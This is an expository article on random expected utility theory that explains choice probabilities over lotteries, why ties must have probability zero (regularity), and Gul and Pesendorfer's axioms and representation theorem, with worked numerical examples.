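# Random Expected Utility: Choice Probabilities, Ties and Regularity

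## Lotteries, utility functions and choice probabilities

Random expected utility is a model of how people choose among gambles when their choices vary. Expected utility, the standard theory of choice under risk, gives each person a fixed utility function, which assigns a value to each possible prize, and so predicts the same choice every time. But people who face the same options again, minutes or days later, reverse a substantial fraction of their choices, according to Tomasz Strzalecki's textbook *Stochastic Choice Theory*. Random expected utility draws a utility function from a probability distribution for each choice, and the person takes the gamble with the highest expected utility under that function. Gul and Pesendorfer's *Random Expected Utility* (2006) gave the model the form that most later work uses.

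Sometimes the randomly drawn utility function has two or more best gambles, and then the model does not determine which of them is chosen.

### Lotteries and the triangle

A prize is anything a person might end up with, and the model assumes finitely many prizes. A lottery is a list of probabilities, one for each prize, that add up to one. Suppose the prizes are 100 dollars, 40 dollars and nothing, in that order. Then (0.5, 0, 0.5) is a coin flip between 100 dollars and nothing, and (0, 1, 0) is 40 dollars for certain.

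With three prizes, the first two probabilities determine the third, so every lottery is a point in the plane. If the horizontal axis is the chance of 100 dollars and the vertical axis is the chance of 40 dollars, the lotteries fill a right-angled triangle. The corner on the right is the lottery that gives 100 dollars for certain, the top corner gives 40 dollars for certain, and the origin gives nothing for certain. The coin flip is halfway along the bottom edge. With four prizes the lotteries fill a tetrahedron, and with more prizes they fill its higher-dimensional counterparts.

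Two lotteries can also be combined into another lottery. If a person receives the coin flip with probability one half and the sure 40 dollars otherwise, the overall chances are (0.25, 0.5, 0.25). Economists call this a mixture of the two lotteries, and in the triangle it lies on the straight line between them.

### Utility as a direction

An expected-utility function u assigns a number to each prize. The expected utility of a lottery x is the average of these numbers, weighted by the probabilities in x:

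u·x = u₁x₁ + u₂x₂ + u₃x₃

A person with u = (1, 0.6, 0) values the coin flip at 0.5 and the sure 40 dollars at 0.6, so takes the sure money. A person with u = (1, 0.3, 0) values the sure money at 0.3, so takes the coin flip.

Many lists of numbers describe the same taste. Adding a constant c to all three entries raises the expected utility of every lottery by c, because the probabilities sum to one, so no comparison changes. We can therefore subtract u₃ from every entry, which gives the last prize utility zero. Multiplying u by a positive number scales all expected utilities in the same proportion and also changes no choice, while a negative number would reverse the ranking. With three prizes, after subtracting u₃, only the direction of the vector (u₁, u₂) in the plane matters. The exception is u = (0, 0, 0), complete indifference, which has no direction.

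In the triangle, lotteries of equal expected utility lie on parallel lines perpendicular to the arrow, and moving in the arrow's direction leads to a better lottery. Two lotteries are therefore equally good exactly when the arrow is perpendicular to the line that joins them. For the coin flip and the sure 40 dollars, only two directions qualify: (1, 0.5), the taste of someone for whom 40 dollars is worth exactly half as much as 100, and its opposite, the taste of someone who prefers less money.

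When the prizes are sums of money and everyone prefers more to less, a different scale is convenient. Lin (2026), in *On the (Non-)Uniqueness of Random Non-Expected Utility*, sets the utility of the worst prize to zero and that of the best to one. With three prizes, the utility of the middle prize, a number between zero and one, then describes a taste. In the example, this utility is 0.4 for a person who cares only about average winnings, and higher values mean more caution.

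### Menus, choice rules and the two readings

A menu is a finite, nonempty set of lotteries from which someone has to choose one. Gul and Pesendorfer call it a "decision problem". A random choice rule, written ρ, gives the probability that each lottery in a menu is chosen, and these probabilities sum to one within each menu. The rule represents behaviour, the part of the model that is observable in principle, although no experiment could present all of the infinitely many menus.

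Choice probabilities have two interpretations, which Lin calls individual and population. In the individual interpretation, one person chooses repeatedly, and their preferences shift with a state the observer does not see. In the population interpretation, many people choose once each, and the probabilities reflect differences among them. McFadden (2005), in *Revealed stochastic preference*, uses the population interpretation and asks whether the observed distribution of choices could have come from people who each pick what they like best.

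The mathematics is the same for both readings, but different evidence would bear on each. Suppose that 70 percent of choices from a certain menu of two lotteries go to the coin flip. Each person might pick it seven times in ten, or seven people in ten might always pick it. A single round of choices cannot separate these cases, but a second round with the same people can. If everyone draws a fresh taste each time, 42 percent of them should switch (2 × 0.7 × 0.3), whereas nobody should switch if tastes are fixed. A tie between lotteries also means something different on each reading. It is either a moment when one person is indifferent or a group of people who are always indifferent.

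### Probabilities over utility functions

The unobserved part of the model is a probability measure μ over expected-utility functions. Gul and Pesendorfer call it a random utility function, a slightly misleading name, since μ is a measure, not a utility function. If μ puts probability 0.7 on (1, 0.3, 0) and 0.3 on (1, 0.6, 0), the model predicts the coin flip with probability 0.7 and the sure 40 dollars with probability 0.3. The measure can also be continuous. If the utility of 40 dollars is equally likely to fall anywhere between zero and one, the coin flip is better whenever that utility is below one half, so it is chosen with probability 0.5. With three prizes, the tastes for which a given lottery is best form a wedge of directions, and the lottery's choice probability is the probability μ assigns to that wedge.

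An older and still common way of modelling variable choice keeps the utility function fixed and adds a random error to the value of each lottery. *Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* (2026) contrasts that approach with random expected utility, where u itself is random. If the errors can be large enough, a model with errors allows some chance of choosing 0 dollars over a certain 40 dollars. Under random expected utility this cannot happen if every utility function that μ can produce rates 40 dollars above 0 dollars.

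A probability measure is finitely additive if, for any finite number of mutually exclusive events, the probability that one of them occurs is the sum of their probabilities. It is countably additive if the same holds for infinite sequences of such events. Textbook probability theory assumes countable additivity, but Gul and Pesendorfer's definition of a random utility function requires only finite additivity.

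A simple example shows that a finitely additive measure need not be countably additive. Let t be the amount by which a person's utility for 40 dollars exceeds one half, with 0 < t ≤ 1/2, and let the events be finite unions of intervals in this range. Give an event probability one if it contains every number between zero and some positive bound, and probability zero otherwise. Two disjoint events cannot both have probability one. An event with probability zero contains no numbers within some distance of zero, and the same is true of any finite union of such events. The measure is therefore finitely additive. Now divide the range into the intervals (1/3, 1/2], (1/4, 1/3], (1/5, 1/4], and so on. Each has probability zero, but their union is the whole range, which has probability one, so the measure is not countably additive.

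Under this measure, the excess t is positive with probability one, and for any given positive number, t is also smaller than that number with probability one. The measure describes a person who is as close as anyone can be to indifference between the coin flip and the sure 40 dollars, but who always takes the sure money. Measures of this type appear in Gul and Pesendorfer's *Supplement to "Random Expected Utility"* (2006) whenever a second utility function decides between lotteries that the first one rates equal, so the example is less artificial than it looks.

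### Where the model comes from

The idea of random utility is older than its use for lotteries. In 1927 the psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed that when a person compares two things, the value they perceive in each fluctuates from occasion to occasion, and they pick the one with the higher value at the time. Jacob Marschak brought the idea into economics around 1960. He and H. D. Block asked which choice probabilities over a finite set of options could arise from a probability distribution over rankings of those options.

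Their answer was a set of inequalities. For example, if someone picks x over y 80 percent of the time and x over z 70 percent of the time, then x ranks below y in 20 percent of the rankings and below z in 30 percent, so it must rank above both in at least half of them. If the person picks x from all three options less than half the time, no distribution over rankings fits. Saito (2019) describes the later results in *Lecture Note on the Theory of Random Utility Models*. Block and Marschak had proved that their inequalities are necessary for such a distribution to exist. In 1978 the mathematical psychologist Jean-Claude Falmagne proved that they are also sufficient, and in 1986 Salvador Barberà and Prasanta Pattanaik, unaware of Falmagne's work, found the same result in economics.

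Daniel McFadden and Marcel Richter developed a different test in the 1970s but published it only around 1990. For any list of choices from menus, the sum of their probabilities may not exceed the largest number of those choices that a single utility function could produce together. For example, no ranking can put x above y, y above z and z above x, so the probabilities of these three choices can total at most two. Stoye (2018), in *Revealed Stochastic Preference*, reduced the proof to one paragraph and extended the result to data in which people may choose several options at once. McFadden also made random utility a practical tool for estimating demand, the multinomial logit model, and in Access Magazine he credited Thurstone, Marschak and the psychologist R. Duncan Luce with the groundwork.

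In all this work the options could be anything, such as bus routes, meals or candidates. Lotteries have more structure because they can be mixed, and under expected utility the value of a mixture is the average of the values of its parts, weighted by the mixing probabilities. Gul and Pesendorfer restricted μ to utility functions of this kind and characterised the resulting choice rules. One of their conditions is a probabilistic version of the independence axiom, the central assumption of expected utility theory.

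### Two meanings of "regularity"

The literature uses "regular" and "regularity" for two unrelated properties. Gul and Pesendorfer call the measure μ regular if, in every menu, the probability of drawing a utility function with more than one best lottery is zero. Many other authors use "regularity" for a property of the choice rule ρ, that adding an option to a menu never raises the probability of choosing one that was already there. Saito states this property as an axiom under that name, and *Deliberately Stochastic* (2018) uses "Regularity/Monotonicity" as a single term. Gul and Pesendorfer call it monotonicity, which avoids the confusion. A measure that produces ties is not regular in Gul and Pesendorfer's sense, but if a second utility function settles the ties, the resulting choices are still monotone.

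Falmagne used a more descriptive name for the absence of ties, "non-coincidence", meaning that two different options have the same utility with probability zero. In his setting the condition is mild, because with finitely many options one can consider only utility functions that give each option a different number. This is not possible for lotteries over three or more prizes, because there are infinitely many of them and every expected-utility function gives some different lotteries the same utility.

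In the example of the coin flip and the sure 40 dollars, suppose μ puts probability 0.5 on the utility function (1, 0.3, 0), 0.3 on (1, 0.6, 0) and 0.2 on (1, 0.5, 0). People with the first utility function choose the coin flip, and people with the second choose the sure money. People with the third are indifferent, since both options are worth 0.5 to them. The coin flip is therefore chosen with probability at least 0.5 and the sure money with probability at least 0.3, but μ does not determine how the remaining 0.2 is divided between them.

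## How a measure over utility functions yields choices, and why ties must have probability zero

To turn a measure μ into choice probabilities, we need to know which utility functions lead a person to which lottery. For a menu D and a lottery x in it, let N(D,x) be the set of utility functions for which x is a best lottery in D, possibly one of several:

N(D,x) = {u : u·x ≥ u·y for every y in D}

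Let N⁺(D,x) be the set of utility functions for which x is strictly better than every other lottery in D. The two sets differ only in the utility functions for which x ties for best. As before, the last prize has utility zero, so with three prizes a utility function is a point (u₁, u₂) in the plane.

### Cones of utility functions

The condition u·x ≥ u·y is the same as u·(x − y) ≥ 0, which restricts u to one side of a flat boundary through the origin. With three prizes this boundary is a line, and N(D,x) is the intersection of the half-planes for all the other lotteries y. If u is in N(D,x), so is every positive multiple of u. If u and v are both in N(D,x), so is u + v, because a lottery that is best under both u and v is also best under their sum. A set with these two properties is called a convex cone. In the plane it usually looks like a wedge with its tip at the origin.

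Suppose the lotteries in the menu do not all lie on one line in the triangle, and draw the smallest convex polygon that contains them. If the polygon has an angle of θ degrees at the corner x, then the wedge N(D,x) spans 180 − θ degrees, so a lottery at a sharper corner is best for a wider range of tastes. A lottery partway along an edge is best only for the direction that points straight out from that edge and for complete indifference. A lottery in the interior is best only for complete indifference.

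The wedges of a menu cover the whole plane, since every utility function has at least one best lottery in a finite menu. They meet only along their edges, where ties occur. For the model to work, μ must assign a probability to every such cone and to every set we can build from cones by taking complements and finite unions. These sets include N⁺(D,x), the part of the plane that remains after we remove N(D,y) for every other lottery y in the menu.

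### The recipe and an example

In this notation, the recipe for choice probabilities is

ρ(x,D) = μ(N(D,x))

Let the three prizes be a book, a concert ticket and a bottle of wine, in that order. Let μ be uniform over all directions, so that a wedge of 36 degrees has probability 36/360, or one tenth. (Amounts of money would be awkward prizes, because μ would then include tastes for less money.) The menu consists of the three sure prizes, which are the corners of the triangle.

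The book is a best choice when u₁ ≥ u₂ and u₁ ≥ 0. With angles measured anticlockwise from the horizontal axis, these are the directions from −90 to 45 degrees, a wedge of 135 degrees. The ticket is a best choice when u₂ ≥ u₁ and u₂ ≥ 0, which gives the 135 degrees from 45 to 180. The wine has utility zero, so it is a best choice when neither of the others has positive utility, which gives the 90 degrees from 180 to 270. The recipe therefore gives probabilities of 3/8 for the book, 3/8 for the ticket and 1/4 for the wine, which sum to one.

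The wine does worse only because we measured the other utilities relative to it. In half of all directions u₁ and u₂ have opposite signs, so the wine ranks between the other two prizes. Which measure counts as uniform depends on this convention, so the uniform measure here is not neutral between the prizes. Here we need only that the measure spreads probability smoothly.

Now change the measure. With probability one half, draw a direction uniformly as before, and with probability one half, take the utility function (1, 1, 0). Someone with this utility function likes the book and the ticket equally and prefers either to the wine. Its direction is 45 degrees, exactly on the edge that the wedges for the book and the ticket share. The new measure gives the following probabilities:

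| Prize | Uniform measure, μ(N) | Half the mass on (1, 1, 0), μ(N⁺) | Half the mass on (1, 1, 0), μ(N) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book | 3/8 | 3/16 | 11/16 |
| Ticket | 3/8 | 3/16 | 11/16 |
| Wine | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| Sum | 1 | 1/2 | 3/2 |

The recipe now gives 11/16, 11/16 and 1/8, which sum to 1.5, so they cannot be choice probabilities. The sum exceeds one by the probability of the tie, because (1, 1, 0) belongs to both N(D, book) and N(D, ticket) and the recipe counts its mass twice.

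The measure implies that the wine has probability 1/8 and that the book has a probability between 3/16 and 11/16, with the ticket taking the rest. An exact figure requires a way to break ties between the book and the ticket, such as a second utility function. Dividing the three values of N by 1.5 would make them sum to one, but it would give the wine a probability of 1/12, although the wine is the only best prize in 1/8 of the draws. Replacing N by N⁺ would make the probabilities sum to one half, because people with the utility function (1, 1, 0) would choose nothing.

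In general, the sum of μ(N(D,x)) over the lotteries x in a menu D is the expected number of best lotteries, because the recipe counts each utility function once for every lottery that is best under it. Suppose we add a fourth option to the menu, a lottery that gives the book or the ticket with equal chances. Three options are now best under (1, 1, 0). The recipe gives 11/16 for the book, 11/16 for the ticket, 1/8 for the wine and 1/2 for the new lottery, for a total of 2. A tie is no more likely than before, but the excess over 1 has doubled because each tie now involves two extra best lotteries instead of one.

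### Why ties must have probability zero

The recipe gives a random choice rule if and only if μ(N⁺(D,x)) = μ(N(D,x)) for every menu D and every lottery x in it. Yang and Kopylov (2023), in *Random Quasi-Linear Utility*, prove the corresponding result for goods with prices, where a person's utility from a purchase is the value of the good minus its price. Their argument carries over to lotteries almost unchanged.

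Suppose first that the recipe does give a random choice rule, and take any lottery x in a menu D. A utility function outside N(D,y) for every other lottery y must have x as its only best lottery. So N⁺(D,x) is the complement of the union of the sets N(D,y) with y ≠ x. The probability of a union is at most the sum of the probabilities, and therefore

μ(N⁺(D,x)) ≥ 1 − Σ μ(N(D,y)), where the sum is over all y ≠ x in D.

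The recipe's probabilities sum to one by assumption, so the right-hand side equals μ(N(D,x)). But N⁺(D,x) is a subset of N(D,x) and cannot have a higher probability, so the two sets have equal probability.

For the converse, suppose the two probabilities are equal for every lottery in D. The sets N(D,x) cover all utility functions, so their probabilities sum to at least one. The sets N⁺(D,x) do not overlap, because no utility function can have two different lotteries as its only best one, so their probabilities sum to at most one. The two sums are equal by assumption, so both are exactly one. The proof adds the probabilities of only finitely many events, so it needs only finite additivity.

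The condition is equivalent to regularity, which means that ties for best place have probability zero. Checking pairs of lotteries is enough, because a measure μ is regular if and only if the set {u : u·x = u·y} has measure zero for every two distinct lotteries x and y. If μ is regular, this set has measure zero because it is the difference between N({x, y}, x) and N⁺({x, y}, x). Conversely, any u in N(D,x) but not in N⁺(D,x) gives x and some other lottery in D the same expected utility. If all the sets for pairs have measure zero, the difference between N(D,x) and N⁺(D,x) therefore lies in a finite union of sets of measure zero, so it also has measure zero.

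Gul and Pesendorfer prove in their supplement that regular measures are the only ones compatible with exactly one random choice rule. For any other measure, some menu of two lotteries has a positive probability of a tie, and different ways of breaking that tie produce different choice probabilities. Lin describes the connection between behaviour and model as "not tight" in this case. He solves this by changing the data, so that an observation is the whole set of best lotteries instead of a single choice.

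### What regularity looks like geometrically

With three prizes, the utility functions that give lotteries x and y the same expected utility form a line through the origin. With four prizes they form a plane in three-dimensional space, and with more prizes a hyperplane, its higher-dimensional counterpart. Every hyperplane through the origin arises in this way. We can find two lotteries that produce a given hyperplane by starting from the lottery that gives all prizes equal chances and taking a small step in each direction at right angles to the hyperplane. So a measure is regular exactly when every hyperplane through the origin has probability zero.

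Gul and Pesendorfer call this property full-dimensionality and state it in terms of cones. Their Lemma 2 shows that μ is regular if and only if it gives probability zero to every flat-sided cone of lower dimension than the space of utility functions. The two versions are equivalent because every such cone lies in a hyperplane, and every hyperplane is itself such a cone.

With three prizes, the cones of lower dimension are the origin (complete indifference), the rays (each a single taste) and the lines (each a pair of opposite tastes). A measure is therefore regular if and only if no single taste, including complete indifference, has positive probability. For money prizes, with the worst at utility zero and the best at one, this means that no particular utility for the middle prize has positive probability. This holds in the example where the utility of 40 dollars was equally likely to fall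 anywhere between zero and one.

With four or more prizes, ties can have positive probability even when no single taste does. Suppose the prizes are a red mug, a blue mug, a pen and nothing, that nobody cares about the colour of a mug, and that the values of a mug and of the pen vary smoothly from draw to draw. Then no single taste has positive probability, but every utility function that μ can produce has u₁ = u₂. All the mass therefore lies in one plane, and the red and blue mugs tie with probability one.

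A measure can also be concentrated on a thin set and still be regular, provided that the set is curved. Suppose the prizes are 30, 20, 10 and 0 dollars, and a person's utility for m dollars is m raised to the power r, where r varies smoothly between zero and one. This family has a single parameter, in a space with three dimensions. Write d₁, d₂ and d₃ for the differences between two lotteries in the chances of 30, 20 and 10 dollars. The lotteries tie when

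d₁·3ʳ + d₂·2ʳ + d₃ = 0

After dividing by 10ʳ, the left-hand side of the equation for a tie changes direction at most once as r increases, so two different lotteries tie at no more than two values of r. Under a smooth distribution of r, those values have probability zero, so the measure is regular. Economists who estimate risk aversion with a one-parameter family like this one and such a distribution therefore do not have to worry about ties, although the family excludes most conceivable tastes.

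Regular measures exist for any number of prizes. One construction assigns each cone the share of the unit ball's volume that lies inside it. This measure is regular because cones of lower dimension have no volume. Gul and Pesendorfer use such a volume measure, which for three prizes is the uniform measure over directions.

### Every utility function has ties somewhere

Every expected-utility function over three or more prizes has a tie in some menu, which can make regularity seem impossible to satisfy. For instance, a person with the utility function (1, m, 0) is indifferent between 40 dollars for certain and a lottery that gives 100 dollars with probability m and otherwise nothing.

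Regularity requires that, for any menu fixed in advance, the probability of drawing a utility function with a tie in that menu is zero. This can hold even if every utility function has a tie in some menu. Similarly, a number drawn uniformly between zero and one is certain to take some value, although any value named beforehand has probability zero. If μ is countably additive, the probability of a tie is also zero across any infinite sequence of menus, provided that all the menus are fixed in advance.

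Ties can have positive probability when an experimenter adapts the menus to the participants. Suppose she asks each participant what chance of winning 100 dollars would be as good as a certain 40 dollars, then offers them that choice. If tastes are fixed and the answers are accurate, every participant is indifferent, even if μ is regular across the population. This does not violate regularity, because participants face different menus, each of which depends on the recipient's own taste. If the utility function is instead drawn afresh and independently for every choice, the earlier answer does not help predict the current taste, and the tie again has probability zero.

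### One fixed utility function

The simplest measure assigns probability one to a single utility function u, which gives ordinary expected utility theory. Whether this measure is regular depends on the number of prizes.

With two prizes, a lottery is described by the chance x₁ of the first prize, and its expected utility is u₁x₁ because the second prize has utility zero. Two distinct lotteries have different values of x₁, so their expected utilities differ unless u₁ is zero. The measure is therefore regular exactly when it assigns probability zero to u₁ = 0, which is complete indifference. Geometrically, the space of utility functions is a line, and the only cone of lower dimension is the origin.

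With three or more prizes, a fixed utility function u is never regular. To prove this, we choose a list of numbers d, one for each prize and not all zero, that sum to zero and satisfy u·d = 0. Such a list exists because two equations of this kind in three or more unknowns always have a solution other than zero. We then start from the lottery that gives every prize the same chance, and add a small positive multiple of d to get x and subtract it to get y. If the multiple is small enough, x and y are both lotteries. They are different and u·x = u·y, so the menu {x, y} has a tie with probability one.

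For u = (1, 0.6, 0), the vector d = (0.6, −1, 0.4) satisfies both equations. Adding a fifth of d to the lottery (0.3, 0.4, 0.3) gives x = (0.42, 0.2, 0.38), and subtracting a fifth of d gives y = (0.18, 0.6, 0.22). Both have expected utility 0.54.

The same argument excludes every measure that gives positive probability to any single taste, including the one with probability 0.7 on (1, 0.3, 0) and 0.3 on (1, 0.6, 0). That measure gave definite choice probabilities for the coin flip and the sure 40 dollars, but it does not for the menu {x, y}. People with the first taste prefer x, which is worth 0.48 to them against 0.36 for y, while people with the second are indifferent. The recipe therefore gives x a probability of 1 and y a probability of 0.3. So a measure can give definite choice probabilities in thousands of menus and still not be regular.

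This matters most when the model describes a population. A real population is finite, so if people's tastes are fixed, the distribution of tastes puts positive probability on each person's taste. Yang and Kopylov raise the same difficulty for McFadden's model of demand, in which utility is a random value minus a cost. McFadden assumed that "the probability of ties is zero", which excludes any finite population. Yang and Kopylov consider this a problem for welfare analysis, among other uses. Their own model allows ties and breaks them with a fixed rule.

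How serious the problem is depends on how much people's tastes differ. Suppose that 200 people choose among lotteries over three money prizes, that all of them prefer more money to less, and that no two have the same taste. Any two distinct lotteries tie for at most one possible utility of the middle prize, and so for at most one person. The recipe's probabilities for that pair therefore sum to at most 1.005. A regular measure is a reasonable approximation for such a group. It is a poor one if 60 of the 200 care only about average winnings, because two distinct lotteries with the same average then tie with probability 0.3.

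### Regularity and countable additivity are separate properties

A countably additive measure need not be regular, although smooth distributions such as the uniform measure are both. With three prizes, a point mass on the utility function (1, 0.6, 0) is countably additive but not regular. It gives probability one to every event that contains this utility function and zero to every other event. At most one event in a sequence of disjoint events can contain it, so the probabilities add up correctly and the measure is countably additive.

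A measure can also be regular without being countably additive. One example is the finitely additive measure described earlier, under which a person's utility for 40 dollars exceeds one half by less than any given positive number. It gives probability zero to each single taste, so it is regular with three prizes. Averaging it with the point mass on (1, 0.6, 0) produces a measure that is neither regular nor countably additive.

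## Ruling ties out: Gul and Pesendorfer's representation theorem

The most direct way to deal with ties is to admit only regular measures. Each measure then yields exactly one random choice rule. Gul and Pesendorfer show that some regular measure reproduces a person's choice probabilities exactly if and only if those probabilities satisfy four axioms, none of which refers to utility functions. The theorem therefore identifies which behaviour the model allows under regularity, and this is the best argument for accepting regularity.

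### The four axioms

Monotonicity means, as before, that adding options to a menu never raises the choice probability of a lottery already in it. In the example with the book, the concert ticket and the bottle of wine, under the uniform measure over directions, people choose the book from all three prizes with probability 3/8. Without the wine they choose it with probability 1/2, because the book beats the ticket in half of all directions. Customers would violate the axiom if 40 percent of them picked the book over the ticket, but 50 percent picked it once wine was also on offer. Similarly, in deterministic choice, the best option in a large menu is still the best in any smaller menu that contains it.

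A rule is linear if mixing every lottery in a menu with the same lottery, in the same proportion, leaves the choice probabilities unchanged. Suppose 70 percent of people prefer a coin flip for 100 dollars to a sure 40 dollars. If each option instead goes ahead with probability one quarter and otherwise pays nothing, the choice is between a 12.5 percent chance of 100 dollars and a 25 percent chance of 40 dollars. Linearity requires that 70 percent still choose the chance of 100 dollars. This is the independence axiom applied to choice probabilities. Some people may switch in one direction if equally many switch in the other, because linearity restricts only the overall percentages.

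A rule is extreme if people never choose a lottery that is a mixture of others in the menu. Suppose we add to the coin flip and the sure 40 dollars a lottery that gives one or the other with equal chances. Its expected utility is halfway between theirs, so it can never be the only best option, and extremeness gives it probability zero. Deterministic theory has no exact counterpart, because someone who is indifferent between the coin flip and the sure money may choose the mixture without violating expected utility. McClellon (2015), in *Non-Additive Random Utility Functions*, describes extremeness as a technical axiom that reflects linear indifference curves. But it excludes some recognisable behaviour, such as choosing the mixture in order to hedge.

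Mixture continuity concerns mixtures of two menus. To mix D and D′, we combine each lottery in D with each lottery in D′ in the same proportion. Suppose D′ offers a choice between a sure 40 dollars and nothing, D offers a choice between a sure 100 dollars and nothing, and D has a weight of 0.1 percent. The mixed menu has four lotteries, two close to a sure 40 dollars and two close to nothing. If people choose 40 dollars over nothing 95 percent of the time, the combined share of the two lotteries close to 40 dollars must approach 95 percent as the weight on D shrinks to zero. The deterministic counterpart is the continuity axiom of expected utility theory. Under that axiom, if someone strictly prefers one lottery to another, replacing a small enough part of the better one with a third lottery does not reverse the preference.

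### The theorem

Gul and Pesendorfer's Theorem 2 states that a random choice rule ρ is monotone, linear, extreme and mixture continuous if and only if there is a regular random utility function μ such that

ρ(x,D) = μ(N(D,x)) for every menu D and every lottery x in D.

By their Theorem 1, only one regular measure μ fits a given ρ, though μ may be finitely but not countably additive. If we replace mixture continuity with the stronger axiom of continuity, the theorem describes countably additive measures instead.

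With two prizes, a lottery is just the chance of winning the first prize, so in any menu only the lotteries with the highest and lowest chances are not mixtures of others. The four axioms hold exactly when there is a single number p such that, from every menu of two or more lotteries, people choose the highest chance with probability p and the lowest with probability 1 − p. Here p is the probability of drawing a utility function that favours the first prize.

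### Why a regular measure satisfies the axioms

One half of the theorem follows from simple properties of the cones N(D,x). Monotonicity holds because, when we add a lottery y to the menu D, x must also be at least as good as y, so N(D ∪ {y}, x) is a subset of N(D,x) and cannot have a higher probability.

For linearity, suppose we mix every lottery in D with y in the same proportion. Under any utility function, the expected utility of each lottery shrinks by the same factor and shifts by the same amount, so the ranking stays the same. The cones, and therefore the probabilities, do not change.

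Extremeness is the axiom that needs regularity. If x is a mixture of other lotteries in D, then x can be best only when all of those lotteries are also best. The set N⁺(D,x), where x is the only best lottery, is therefore empty. Regularity makes the probability of N(D,x) equal to that of N⁺(D,x), so both are zero.

Finally, consider a mixture of D and D′ with positive weight on both. The expected utility of a mixed lottery is a weighted average, so it is highest when the lottery combines a best lottery x from D with a best lottery x′ from D′. The cone for the mixture of x and x′ is therefore the intersection of N(D,x) and N(D′,x′), for any positive weights. As the weight on D goes to zero, every mixture that contains x′ approaches x′. The cones of these mixtures together make up N(D′,x′), and by regularity their overlaps have probability zero, so their probabilities add up to ρ(x′,D′). The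 choice probabilities therefore do not jump when the weight on D reaches zero.

### From choice probabilities to a measure

The harder half of the proof constructs the measure from a rule that satisfies the four axioms. The obvious definition sets μ(N(D,x)) equal to ρ(x,D). This is well defined only if two menus that produce the same cone also produce the same choice probability.

For example, consider the menu of three sure prizes and a second menu with these lotteries over the book, the ticket and the wine:

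| Lottery | Book | Ticket | Wine |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

Lottery A is best when neither the book nor the ticket is better than the wine, which is also when the sure wine is best in the menu of sure prizes. The two menus differ in shape, so linearity alone does not link them.

The proof mixes each sure prize half and half with A, and mixes A, B and C half and half with the wine, so the wine and A both become the lottery c = (0.1, 0.1, 0.8). By linearity, the choice probabilities don't change. The menu of sure prizes becomes c, (0.6, 0.1, 0.3) and (0.1, 0.6, 0.3), and the other menu becomes c, (0.25, 0.1, 0.65) and (0.1, 0.15, 0.75).

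The last two lotteries lie on the lines that join c to the other two lotteries in the first menu, so they are mixtures of lotteries in that menu. If we add them to it, extremeness gives them both probability zero, so the probabilities of the three original lotteries still sum to one. By monotonicity none of these three probabilities has risen, so none has fallen. If we then remove (0.6, 0.1, 0.3) and (0.1, 0.6, 0.3), we get the second menu, and by monotonicity the probability of c cannot fall. So people choose A from its menu at least as often as they choose the wine from the menu of sure prizes.

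The proof of the reverse inequality shrinks the first menu towards c by mixing each of its lotteries with c, with a weight of 0.95 on c. Linearity keeps the probability of c the same. The other two lotteries become (0.125, 0.1, 0.775) and (0.1, 0.125, 0.775), which are mixtures of lotteries in the second menu, so the same argument applies with the menus exchanged. The two probabilities are therefore equal. The method works for any two menus with the same cone, because the other lotteries then lie in the same range of directions from the one in question.

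The next step uses mixture continuity to show that the probabilities of adjoining cones add up. In the menu of sure prizes, the cone for the book consists of the directions from −90 to 45 degrees. The direction at zero degrees, where the ticket and the wine are equally good, divides this cone in two. We can observe the two pieces by mixing the menu of sure prizes, weighted at 99 percent, with a menu of just the ticket and the wine.

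The mixed menu contains two lotteries that are almost certain to give the book. One adds a 1 percent chance of the ticket and the other a 1 percent chance of the wine. The lottery with the ticket is best for directions from 0 to 45 degrees, and the one with the wine for directions from −90 to 0. Choice probabilities depend only on cones, so the probabilities of choosing these lotteries stay the same as the 1 percent shrinks toward zero. Mixture continuity requires their sum to approach the probability of choosing the book from the menu of sure prizes, and since the sum is constant, it must equal that probability. Under the uniform measure, the two pieces have probabilities 1/8 and 1/4, which add up to 3/8.

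Any flat cut through the origin is the set of ties for some pair of lotteries, so we can repeat this for every cone and every cut. We still have to extend μ from cones to the rest of the algebra, which contains all the sets we can build from cones by complements and finite unions. Apart from boundaries, each of these sets divides into finitely many cones. Cones of lower dimension belong to lotteries that are mixtures of others, so extremeness gives them probability zero and we can ignore boundaries. We define the probability of a set as the sum of the probabilities of its cones. Any two ways of dividing a set give the same total, because we can make the cuts from both at once and add up the smaller pieces in either order.

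A menu with a single lottery has the whole space as its cone, and people choose that lottery with probability one, so μ assigns the whole space probability one. The measure μ is regular because cones of lower dimension have probability zero. The argument handles only finitely many cuts, so it shows that μ is finitely additive but not that it is countably additive.

### Why only one measure fits

Uniqueness follows from the same facts. If two regular measures produce the same random choice rule, they give every cone N(D,x) the same probability, namely ρ(x,D). Every set in the algebra is a finite union of these cones, apart from boundaries that have probability zero under both measures, so the two measures agree everywhere.

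Lin gives a different proof for money prizes that needs only menus of two lotteries. With prizes of 100 dollars, 40 dollars and nothing, a taste is the utility m of 40 dollars. People choosing between a sure 40 dollars and a gamble that pays 100 dollars with probability p take the gamble when m is less than p, so the choice probabilities for all p from zero to one give the entire distribution of m. With more prizes, Lin compares one fixed lottery with others close to it. These choice probabilities determine the distribution of every weighted sum of the utilities, and by the Cramér-Wold theorem, those distributions determine the joint distribution of the utilities.

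This uniqueness depends on the options being lotteries. When the options are a finite set without further structure, different distributions over rankings can produce identical choices, as Lin notes, citing Peter Fishburn's 1998 work. Suppose there is now a fourth prize, a pen. In population 1, half the people rank the prizes book, ticket, wine, pen, and half rank them ticket, book, pen, wine. In population 2, half rank them book, ticket, pen, wine, and half rank them ticket, book, wine, pen. From any menu of sure prizes, the two populations choose each prize in the same proportions. In both, half choose the book and half the ticket whenever both are available, and half choose the wine and half the pen when those are the only options.

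In population 1, the people who prefer the book to the ticket also prefer the wine to the pen, while in population 2 they prefer the pen. We can distinguish the populations by their choices from an even mixture of the menus {book, ticket} and {wine, pen}. This mixture contains four coin flips, including one between the book and the wine. Half of population 1 chooses that coin flip, and nobody in population 2 does.

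### What goes wrong without each axiom

In their supplement, Gul and Pesendorfer show that none of the axioms is redundant. For each one, they construct a rule that violates it and satisfies the other three. Three of these rules need only two prizes, so a lottery can be described by a number between zero and one, the chance of winning the second prize.

Under the rule that is not monotone, people choose only the lowest or highest lottery in a menu. They choose the lowest with probability equal to the largest gap between neighboring lotteries divided by the distance from the lowest to the highest. From the menu {0, 1} they always choose 0, because the only gap spans the whole menu. Adding 0.5 halves the largest gap, so they choose 0 and 1 with probability one half each. This raises the probability of choosing 1 from zero to one half, which monotonicity rules out.

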